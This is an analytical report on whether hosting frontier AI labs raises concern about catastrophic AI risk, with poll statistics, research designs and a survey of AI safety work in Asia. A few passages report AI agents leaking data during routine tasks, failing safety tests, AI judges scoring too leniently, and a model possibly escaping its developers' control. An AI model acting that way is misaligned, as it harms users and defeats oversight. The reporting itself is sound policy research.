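| India | ½: voluntary guidelines list loss of control | 0: no known frontier testing | 0: 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission | 0: dropped its permission rule in 2024 | ½ |

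## How much a comparison of so few countries can show

Only three countries, the United States, Britain and China, host frontier labs, so any comparison between them and other countries depends heavily on the peculiarities of each host. A gap between the two groups can easily arise by chance, and one unusual country can create or reverse it. A poll of young adults in all three hosts and four Asian countries without a frontier lab makes it possible to measure both problems.

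### A test with seven countries

In July and August 2025, the polling firm GlobeScan asked 31,960 people in 33 markets to rate the seriousness of a list of possible global problems. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share of Generation Z who called the dangers of AI "very serious". Among host countries, the share was 40% in the United States, 30% in Britain and 13% in China. Among non-host countries, it was 40% in India, 30% in Singapore, 21% in South Korea and 12% in Japan. The hosts average 27.7% and the non-hosts 25.8%, a gap of 1.9 points in the direction the proximity hypothesis predicts.

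A permutation test measures how often a gap at least that large would appear if hosting had nothing to do with the answers. It keeps the seven percentages fixed and gives the label "host" to each of the 35 possible sets of three countries. The real hosts' percentages add up to 83, so the test counts the sets that total 83 or more. India, Singapore and South Korea count, with 91, while the United States, Britain and Japan just miss, with 82. In all, 15 of the 35 sets reach 83, so labels assigned at random would produce a lead at least this large 43% of the time (a one-sided p-value of 0.43).

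Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat chance as an unlikely explanation, and a comparison of seven countries can barely produce one. Even if all three hosts had scored higher than all four non-hosts, the p-value would be about 0.03, because there are only 35 ways to pick three countries from seven. With one host missing, as in most polls that leave out China, there are 15 ways to pick two countries from six, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.07. The test would have missed anything but a very large and consistent effect, so a p-value of 0.43 doesn't show that hosting has no effect.

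The gap also depends on which countries are in the comparison:

| Change to the comparison | Hosts | Non-hosts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 25.8 | +1.9 |
| Count Britain as a non-host | 26.5 | 26.6 | −0.1 |
| Drop China | 35.0 | 25.8 | +9.3 |
| Drop India | 27.7 | 21.0 | +6.7 |
| Drop Japan | 27.7 | 30.3 | −2.7 |
| Drop the United States | 21.5 | 25.8 | −4.3 |

The direction of the gap between hosts and non-hosts depends on whether Britain counts as a host because of DeepMind. Leaving out China because of doubts about its polls could show hosts worrying much more, while leaving out the United States as a special case could show the opposite. The three hosts differ by up to 27 points, about 14 times the gap between the groups.

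Using all 33 markets helps only a little. The 30 without a frontier lab average 25.3%, and about a third of the 5,456 possible sets of three markets have an average at least as high as that of the three hosts. Many of the extra markets, such as Kenya and Peru, also differ from the hosts in wealth and technical capability, so even a clear result would have been hard to interpret.

The test treats each percentage as exact, but each is a survey estimate. GlobeScan interviewed about 970 people per market. If a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, a figure of 30% would have a margin of error of about six points. Young adults also may not represent their countries. GlobeScan's *Global Youth Concerns 2025* (2025) finds that Generation Z, which it defines as people born between 1996 and 2010, is consistently more concerned than older people about systemic social issues. Respondents could also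 have taken "the dangers of artificial intelligence" to mean unemployment as easily as extinction.

Results are equally unstable for a survey question closer to catastrophe. Since 2023 Ipsos has asked people in 30 countries how real they consider the threat that, within a year, an AI-based defence system will escape human control and endanger humanity. *Citizens of 30 Countries Assess Threats and Engagement in International Affairs* (Bricker, 2024) reports that 60% of Americans and 55% of Britons called the threat real in autumn 2024, compared with 72% of Indians, 66% of Singaporeans, 58% of Japanese and 54% of South Koreans. The two host countries averaged five points less than the four non-hosts, whereas a year earlier they had averaged about four points more. Over that year concern fell in both hosts and rose in the other four countries, although none of the six had gained or lost a frontier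 lab.

### Countries influence one another

The permutation test also assumes that each country is an independent observation, but neighbours copy each other, and countries with a common history share laws, religions and newspapers. Scholars call this Galton's problem. Americans and Canadians had the most negative views on whether AI would improve society in a 2026 poll described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. If Canadians got much of their pessimism from American media, the two countries are closer to one observation than to two.

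Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, tested how often similarities between nearby nations can produce false correlations. They generated artificial data for 236 nations in which nearby nations resembled each other on two traits, but neither trait affected the other. When the resemblance was strong, ordinary regression wrongly found a link in as many as 77% of the datasets, instead of the 5% expected by chance. Adjusting for latitude or longitude still left the error rate above 50%. When the researchers reanalysed 12 published correlations with a model that accounts for how close nations are in geography and language, half were compatible with no association.

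The problem has no standard solution. *Non-Independence of Nations*, a later paper on it, cautions against using one solution for every case. Seven countries are also far too few to estimate how strongly each influences the others.

A comparison can also miss a real effect if labs in one country affect opinion in another. If warnings from Californian labs raised concern by ten points in both the United States and Canada, comparing the two would show no effect of hosting. A null result is therefore evidence against the claim that a lab's location matters, but it is weak evidence about whether labs alarm people.

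### Translations and answering habits

*Beyond the machine* reports a November 2024 survey in which people in Britain and Japan rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7. The average was 3.41 in Japan and 2.48 in Britain. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, and it fits the hypothesis that host countries worry more if people who trust AI less also fear it more. But Japanese respondents tend to choose middle answers, which could produce part of the gap because their average is nearer the scale's midpoint of 4. The two samples also came from different companies' online panels, which may attract different kinds of people.

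Translation is another source of error. "Danger", "threat" and "concern" have no exact equivalents in Japanese or Hindi, and a slightly stronger word can move a national figure by several points. Flanders and Nungsari could not establish that the World Values Survey's question on AI meant the same thing in all 24 of their countries. Their estimate of the share of people in a country with any view of AI to report also changed by up to 32 points depending on how they counted "don't know" answers.

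Ipsos' survey also covers nine other threats, which allows a rough check on whether Americans are readier than the Japanese to call any threat real. On natural disasters the two were equal, at 85% each, so the Japanese don't avoid alarming answers in general. Averaged over the nine threats, though, the figure was 78% for Americans and 69% for the Japanese. Fear of an AI defence system was 18 points below that average in the United States and 11 points below it in Japan, so by this measure the Japanese were relatively more worried about AI. The adjustment is crude, because Americans' higher average may partly reflect more exposure to terrorism and violence, not just a greater readiness to report threats.

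### Caution in China

Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how much caution changes people's answers in China. They show half the respondents three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, then ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.

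Such experiments have produced very different estimates of how far people in China overstate their support for the authorities. *Making the List* cites a face-to-face survey from 2012–13 that found only 4 percentage points of hidden distrust, while later online experiments have put the overstatement at more than 25 points. AI is a less dangerous subject than the Communist Party, so people are probably less cautious when answering questions about it, but these results don't show how large the correction should be.

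If respondents in China hid 15 points of concern out of caution, the country's true figure in the GlobeScan poll would be 28%, and the hosts' lead would grow from 1.9 to 6.9 points, but the p-value would still be 0.29. The correction might also need to go in the other direction, because the Chinese government now publishes warnings about loss of control over AI, and some respondents may think that concern is the approved answer.

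### National averages and individuals

Since a person's country explains so little of the variation in attitudes to AI, groups within one country can differ widely. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When Harvard's undergraduate association put the same statement to 273 students in 2024, about 40% agreed. The polls were a year apart and the student sample was small, but the gap of about 30 points within one host country is nearly twice the gap Deltapoll found between South Korea and Germany on almost the same statement.

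A pattern among countries can even be the opposite of the pattern among people, and inferring individual attitudes from national averages is called the ecological fallacy. The United States is a highly educated, well-connected country and one of the most worried about AI in daily life. Yet Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI* reports that people with less education and those who go online less often are particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. Similarly, a high average level of worry in a host country could come from people who have never met anyone from a lab.

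### The same question in more countries

The most obvious improvement would be to ask the same question about catastrophe in 30 or more countries, then adjust for wealth and language. The figure of 30 comes from *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects*, in which Bryan and Jenkins simulated surveys with known differences between countries and varied the number of countries from five to 100. They recommend at least 25 countries when the answer is a quantity and at least 30 when it is yes or no. With fewer, standard software understates the uncertainty, and researchers "will conclude too often that a country effect exists when it does not". Each extra control raises the number of countries needed.

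Few suitable surveys exist. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 survey questions, has questions about extinction or catastrophe from 10 countries, compared with 37 for general feelings about AI. Ipsos' question on defence systems comes closest, but it leaves out China and covers only a military route to disaster. Its results also suggest that this kind of fear could be lower, rather than higher, in richer countries. Indonesia, Türkiye, Colombia and India were the most worried in 2024, and Germany and Sweden the least.

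Including more countries would give a better estimate of concern in places without a frontier lab, but it can't increase the number of hosts. National figures in the Ipsos survey are typically about eight points from the average. With that spread, average concern in three hosts would have to be roughly nine points higher than in the other countries before chance became an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for wealth and language would lower that threshold if they account for much of the spread. Researchers could also measure how many months each country's best model is behind the frontier, instead of only whether the country is a host, which would make use of the differences among France, South Korea and Indonesia.

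The result would support the hypothesis if people in the United States, Britain and China were each clearly more worried than people in countries of similar wealth and language. It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if people in the host countries were equally or less worried, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out a lead of, say, five points. If the margin ran from −9 to +9 points, the question would stay open.

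### Before and after a country reaches the frontier

Following one country over time removes the influence of traits that don't change, such as its language and religion. South Korea is the best candidate, since its frontier project should start in 2027, and Japan is the natural comparison. Suppose the share of South Koreans who call loss of control a real threat rises from 54% to 64% after a Korean lab reaches the frontier, while the Japanese share rises from 58% to 61%. The estimated effect of hosting would be the ten-point Korean rise minus the three-point Japanese rise, or seven points. Subtracting the Japanese rise removes the effect of any news that alarmed both countries equally.

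The comparison would need several polls before and several after. Britain's figure in the Ipsos series fell by six points in a single year and India's rose by nine, with no change in hosting, so a seven-point movement could be noise. Several earlier polls would also show whether Korean and Japanese opinion had been moving in parallel. The annual Ipsos series can provide some of these polls, and Morning Consult asks its broader question about AI as a threat every month. If its monthly figures go back far enough, they could also show whether Chinese fear rose relative to Japanese fear after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

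A lasting rise in worry in South Korea that began when its lab reached the frontier, with no similar rise in Japan, would support the hypothesis. A rise that began when the project was announced would suggest an effect of publicity or of arguments about the project's cost. Equal changes in the two countries would count against the hypothesis but not refute it, because another Korean event, such as an election or a scandal, could have hidden an effect. The same result in a second country that gained a lab would come close to refuting it.

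### Distance from labs within a country

People in San Francisco and Chicago share a government, a language and most of their national news, but only those in San Francisco are likely to meet lab staff. Comparing the two cities would test the community mechanism with far fewer confounders than comparing countries. Researchers could also compare London with Manchester, or Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, with a Chinese city of similar wealth that has no leading lab.

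The residents of a lab's city also differ from people elsewhere. *Who is concerned about digitalization?*, a study of 30 countries, found that concern about digital technology hardly varies between big cities and remote villages but rises with digital literacy. People in San Francisco could therefore be more worried only because so many of them work with computers. Researchers would have to compare people with similar education, jobs and politics, and would need about 1,600 in each place to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. Following people who move to or from a lab's city would be better still, because researchers could compare each person's concern before and after the move.

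The community mechanism would have strong support if concern declined with distance from the labs among otherwise similar people in all three host countries, and most steeply among AI researchers. If concern did not vary with distance in samples of that size, that would refute the idea that meeting lab staff makes much difference to the public. Hosting labs could still affect concern across the whole country, for instance through national news or briefings to ministers, because those would affect San Francisco and Chicago alike.

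### Blind coding of official documents

In a permutation test, the scores for eight governments support the hypothesis much more strongly than the polls do. If we use the midpoint of any score that is a range, all three hosts score higher than all five of the other governments. Only one of the 56 ways to pick three governments from the eight gives the three highest scorers, so the p-value is about 0.02. But this result depends on the values assumed for missing figures and on the question about stopping a model. If we drop that question and give the unknown staff and money figures the values least favourable to the hypothesis, the p-value rises to 0.23.

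A scorer who knows which countries have frontier labs may also give their governments the benefit of the doubt. Britain gets half a point for its institute's work, and a sceptic could ask whether Singapore would get the same for similar work. To remove this bias, researchers could collect each government's laws, strategies, budgets and test reports up to a fixed date, translate them into one language, and delete the names of countries, agencies and companies. At least two people would then score every document separately, using rules written in advance. They would also guess which country each document came from. If they usually guessed right, the deletions would have failed to hide the countries, which could easily happen with texts as distinctive as a Chinese party decision.

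The hypothesis would gain support if host governments still scored higher on the three questions that don't require power over a lab, and if they kept that lead when any one country was removed. If their lead disappeared when scorers couldn't tell which countries host a lab, the present gap would be largely a product of the scoring. If they still led only on the power to stop a model, that would support the leverage mechanism but would not be evidence that they are more worried.

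## What the pattern implies for AI safety work in Asia

Funders and organisers of AI safety work in Asia have to choose projects before anyone knows why concern differs between countries, and each explanation suggests a different choice. If working near advanced models makes people concerned, the best investment is access to those models. If people pick up concern from colleagues, the best investment is training. A government that sees limits on AI as a threat to its industry may ignore both access and training until safety helps its companies. Where officials already worry but describe the danger in other words, the main task is to find shared aims.

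Each of these answers is already an assumption behind projects in Asia. Their organisers mostly track events, participants and test scores, which don't measure whether anyone became more concerned about catastrophic AI risk.

### Access to models

If the proximity hypothesis is right, concern should rise in South Korea, Japan and India as their own models improve, even if nobody campaigns to raise it. It should rise first among the people who work directly with the models. In South Korea, they include the staff of the AI safety institute, who evaluate every entry in the national model competition for performance and safety every six months.

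There is one suggestive case from India. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* (2026), a list from a British AI safety fellowship, includes a research engineer from Sarvam. She was one of 15 people who built what the list calls India's first sovereign language model, and her project was about how beliefs about oversight affect AI behaviour. Building a model may have led her to safety research, or she may already have been interested. The fellowship also gave her colleagues and a place to work, so the case fits the community explanation equally well.

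The largest effort to give Asian officials practice with advanced models is the joint testing run by the international network of safety institutes. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the nine participants in the third round, which UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes as the network's biggest so far. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Hindi and Telugu, although India doesn't belong to the network. UK AISI led a second part, on hacking.

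Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the AI agents behaved safely in only about 60% to 70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversations. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is only rough. The testers also tried using AI models as judges, but the models' judgments differed from human ones 23% to 28% of the time and were too lenient in most languages.

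South Korea and Singapore have since run their own test of AI agents. Werner reports in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (2026) that the agents leaked data during routine office tasks even when nobody was trying to trick them.

These exercises measure how models behave, and nobody appears to have asked the testers whether the results worried them. The network used public sets of tasks and focused mainly on testing methods, so taking part is closer to a training course than to the private briefings on which the access mechanism relies. Japan's access to Mythos was more likely to provide that kind of proximity. A Tokyo company is now building an environment in which the Japanese institute can test frontier models. The institute could interview its testers before and after they work with each new model, which would cost very little and would provide the most direct evidence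 in Asia on whether access makes people more worried.

Even someone who believes in the proximity hypothesis shouldn't wait. If South Korean officials become concerned only when their country's frontier project produces a dangerous model, they will have strong financial and political reasons to play down the danger. It would be safer to hire testers and decide what would stop a release before the project produces such a model.

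### Training and local organisations

If colleagues and funding matter more than labs, training should work anywhere. AI Safety Tokyo is an early example. Its founder wanted to build a safety community in the city from nothing and, according to the group, paid for the first year out of pocket. Members have since attended several events with Japan's safety institute. The group thinks this contact is especially important because it considers Japan "otherwise very accelerationist", meaning keen to develop AI as fast as possible.

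Japan's wider AI safety community held about 80 events in a year, according to *Case for funding AI safety in Japan*. Volunteers run most of the groups, and many would like to do the work full-time. Most organisations turn down promising opportunities because nobody has the time. An annual conference that began in Tokyo in 2023 moved to Oxford in 2026, partly because Tokyo lacked the funded organisations to keep it there. The page is a funding appeal, so it may overstate how much a lack of money matters. Other organisers think the bigger obstacle is that Japan has no research agenda to give talented people a reason to move there.

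Singapore has paid for more of this work. The Singapore AI Safety Hub, a shared office and events space, drew 112 people to its launch party. Its first fellowship ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026. According to *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open*, fellows received S$5,000 a month, housing and travel, and each project could spend up to US$30,000 on computing, more than double one fellow's total stipend. Mentors came from Oxford and from Tsinghua and Fudan, two leading Chinese universities. The programme finished only this week, so it is too early to know what the fellows will do next.

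AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, works mainly with officials and policy specialists. It says it has engaged more than 2,000 AI governance professionals in 16 countries (AI Safety Asia, 2026), though "engaged" could mean attending one talk or completing a course. It set a more demanding standard for its work at the Delhi summit in February 2026. It asked donors for $60,000 to run a 55-minute session on how governments should handle an AI crisis that crosses borders, followed by two or three private calls with interested governments. It told donors that success would mean three or four concrete proposals in development with governments or institutions, at least one of them with a senior decision-maker's support. The session took place, and the group's press release two weeks later describes the discussion but mentions no such proposals, though some may have followed in private.

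The clearest result comes from the Philippines, which has no frontier lab and isn't close to having one. A legislative researcher who had taken a governance course run by Safe AI Philippines, a local group, helped put the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into the congressional record for the first time, in a measure proposing AI safety standards. In July 2026, a House working group on AI legislation invited Safe AI Philippines to speak. Adding a phrase to a measure is a modest achievement, and the researcher already worked in the House, but it shows that a short course can change what a parliament discusses even in a country without a frontier lab.

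A fellowship with more good applicants than places could test its effect by following both the people it accepted and those it narrowly rejected. Small programmes would need to pool several years of applicants.

### Safety that serves industry

If economic strategy dominates, more training and better access will achieve little until ministers see safety as good for business. Haggard and McKinney therefore recommend presenting safety as a way to help Japanese and Korean exports. In their view, a rule that looks like a foreign constraint undercuts a national strategy built on domestic AI.

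Singapore's government makes a similar argument about itself. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Teo points out that the country owns neither Boeing nor Airbus, but couldn't run a busy airport without caring how aircraft are built and maintained. By analogy, a country that wants companies to use AI widely has to care whether the models are safe, even if it builds none of the leading ones.

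The government is trying to create a market for safety testing. On 18 May 2026 Teo announced a programme to accredit independent companies that test AI systems, the first of its kind in Asia, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). A bank that wants to use an AI agent could then hire an accredited tester instead of relying on the developer's word. The programme's effect will depend on how many companies pay for such tests and what the tests cover.

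The main weakness of this approach for preventing catastrophe is its coverage. A bank will pay to learn whether an agent leaks customers' data, because the bank bears the cost of a leak. It has much less reason to pay for a test of whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon, since most of the victims wouldn't be its customers. Commercial demand will therefore produce skilled testers and good tools, but probably few tests for catastrophic risk unless governments or insurers require them. Teo mentioned insurance schemes as one idea under discussion, and said there was "no easy landing point just yet".

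### Shared aims in different words

The framing explanation predicts that some Asian officials who seem unconcerned would support measures against catastrophe if those measures were described differently. The largest test of this idea is the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which leaders of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) created by declaration on 26 October 2025. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the risks the governments acknowledged, including misinformation, fraud and cross-border harms. Participation is voluntary, and the declaration is not binding and left ministers to work out how to fund the network.

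Yet ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, has described the network in much stronger terms, saying in *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (2025) that the members agree AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, that would rule out the superintelligent systems that American labs are trying to build, but it may only be a reassuring phrase for a speech. Researchers could find out by asking ASEAN officials, without mentioning extinction, which measures they would support to keep AI from surpassing humans.

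So far the network has mostly produced plans. The plans include a secretariat and a governing council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). In January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration and confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (The Star, *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL*, 2026). There is little sign yet that the secretariat has opened, and the network has no known test results.

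Making models safe in Asian languages is the best candidate for a shared aim. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025), in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, point out that a gap in a model's safeguards in one language is a weakness everywhere. A Thai official may want better safeguards in Thai because of the region's scam centres, where hundreds of thousands of people work, many of them victims of trafficking. A British official may want them for fear that a terrorist will ask for weapons instructions in Thai. The same testers and many of the same methods can address both concerns. Ee and Kraprayoon want richer countries to make this work possible by sharing computing power and exchanging researchers with the region.

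Teo told the Delhi audience that ASEAN should start with "near and present dangers", such as AI-generated sexual images and cyberattacks, because her colleagues might otherwise find the conversation too theoretical and lose interest. Her advice is practical, but her reason for it counts somewhat against the framing explanation. If ministers lose interest when the subject turns to remote dangers, they may have little hidden concern to uncover.

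The evidence for hidden concern is a little stronger in Japan. *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* argues that Japanese audiences respond poorly to abstract arguments about a small chance of one specific disaster, and better to a warning that serious social disruption is likely and that the country urgently needs more information. The government's draft rules of November 2026 use similar language about social disruption, but the drafters were also following foreign laws, so the wording can't show that officials were already worried.

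The words used to describe AI risk can also affect which policies people support. Someone who accepts that AI may disrupt society might support surveys and incident reports but see no reason to halt a dangerous model. Organisers who avoid the word "extinction" should therefore check whether their audience supports the measures needed to prevent it.

### How much leverage Asian governments have

Many organisers in the region think Asian governments outside China have no leverage over training compute. These governments can't match American or Chinese spending, and their best engineers can earn far more abroad. They therefore have little say in how labs train new models and little to trade for early access. But they have authority over banks, hospitals and other regulated users of AI, so they can test the systems these users adopt and set conditions for their use. This argument helps explain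 why Singapore has put so much effort into testing and accreditation.

The argument is sound for ordinary harms but much weaker for catastrophic ones, because a model could escape its developers' control, or thieves could steal it, before any company in Asia used it. Testing deployed systems can still help with misuse, especially when testers find a weakness that the developer then fixes for users everywhere.

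Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries such as India and Singapore could matter much more than this account suggests. Their technical argument is that a country gains influence if developers train models in its data centres, if its workers grade the answers that developers use to train models, or if people there can retrain powerful open models.

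The claim about open models has held up best. Chinese companies still release strong models that anyone can download, and a skilled team in Bangalore or Singapore could retrain one to remove its safeguards. The local government would be best placed to stop that team. A government that hosts data centres has a right to ask about large training runs there, but a developer who dislikes the questions can often go elsewhere, so this works better if several countries ask together. Influence through human grading looks weaker than in 2023, because developers now use AI models and automatic checks for much of that work.

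Abungu and colleagues also argue from history that developing countries can shape international rules. In drug patent negotiations, for example, these countries argued that public health should come before intellectual property. Singapore is trying to shape the rules for AI. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution for AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). But the same influence could also work against safety. In climate talks, developing countries argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and Abungu and colleagues consider what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. India's preference for innovation over restraint suggests that this is a serious possibility.

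Neither Japan nor South Korea can afford to outspend the American labs, but both have leverage over compute through the wafers and memory chips their companies supply. Japanese companies also dominate the inspection equipment that advanced chipmaking depends on, according to Haggard and McKinney.

If South Korea used that leverage by withholding memory chips to slow a dangerous project, it would hurt two of its biggest companies and anger the United States, its main ally, so the threat would be credible only in an emergency. Legal powers are easier to use. South Korea's AI law applies to foreign systems that affect its market, and major foreign developers have to appoint an agent in the country. Seoul could request safety information through these agents, and it would gain more if Tokyo requested the same information in the same format.

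### Why "Asia" is a poor unit

A plan for "AI safety in Asia" has to cover both China, which hosts frontier labs, and countries that have barely begun to use their models. AI Safety Asia works in 16 countries, but the ASEAN network does not include China, India, Japan or South Korea, the region's biggest AI powers. Even within Southeast Asia, some countries are much further along than others, according to *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), which examined 11 countries, from Singapore to Laos and Timor-Leste. The report, based partly on six roundtables, finds a persistent gap in national AI risk management plans and recommends more regional cooperation on managing risk.

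China is also a source of safety expertise for its neighbours. In January 2026 Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that helped write the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, held an event in Singapore with support from a government agency there. The event's programme, listed in SGInnovate's *Frontier AI Safety in 2026* (2026), covered that framework, biological misuse and deceptive behaviour by AI. Organisers can therefore find expertise on catastrophic risk within Asia as well as in California.

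Haggard and McKinney warn against treating even Japan and South Korea as a bloc. South Korea has a broad law and is paying for frontier models, so it most urgently needs people who can evaluate them. A funder could place fellows at the institute that already tests the national models. That would be useful whether people become concerned about AI risk through contact with models or through their colleagues, and the government could present it as a way to make Korean AI easier to export.

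Japan has many AI safety volunteers but too few jobs for them. People who run safety events in Tokyo are looking for full-time work, while the country's AI safety institute is short of specialists. Paid training that leads to posts at the institute would address both problems, although limits on civil-service pay would remain.

India needs something more basic, a programme for testing frontier models. It already has engineers who have trained large models from scratch, and many languages in which to test models for weaknesses. Teaching a few dozen of those engineers to test models would probably do more than another summit session. They could start with the open models that Indian companies already use.
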